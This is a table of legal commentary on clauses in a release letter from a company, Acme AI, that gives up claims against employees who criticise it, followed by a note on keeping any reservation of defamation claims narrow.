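| "whether or not Acme AI knows of them" | Under section 1542 of the Civil Code, a general release normally leaves out claims that the releasing party did not suspect. This release is narrower, but the phrase avoids an argument over an old interview. |
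| "recover money or equity, or withhold any benefit" | A company can punish criticism without going to court. |
| "Acme AI's promises to you" | The letter takes nothing away from the employee, so Acme does not need the employee's consent. |
| "your duty to protect its confidential information" | The release covers opinions and public facts. It does not permit anyone to publish trade secrets. |
| "may rely on it" | This supports promissory estoppel for a person who never received the letter but read the published copy. |
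| "with the authority of its board" | Acme cannot easily claim later that the officer had no power to sign. |

The letter does not mention defamation. Acme could still sue over a false and damaging statement of fact, because that claim does not depend on the contract. Some companies will want to add a sentence reserving that claim. They should keep it short and limit it to defamation, since a broad reservation of "all other rights and remedies" could undo much of the release.
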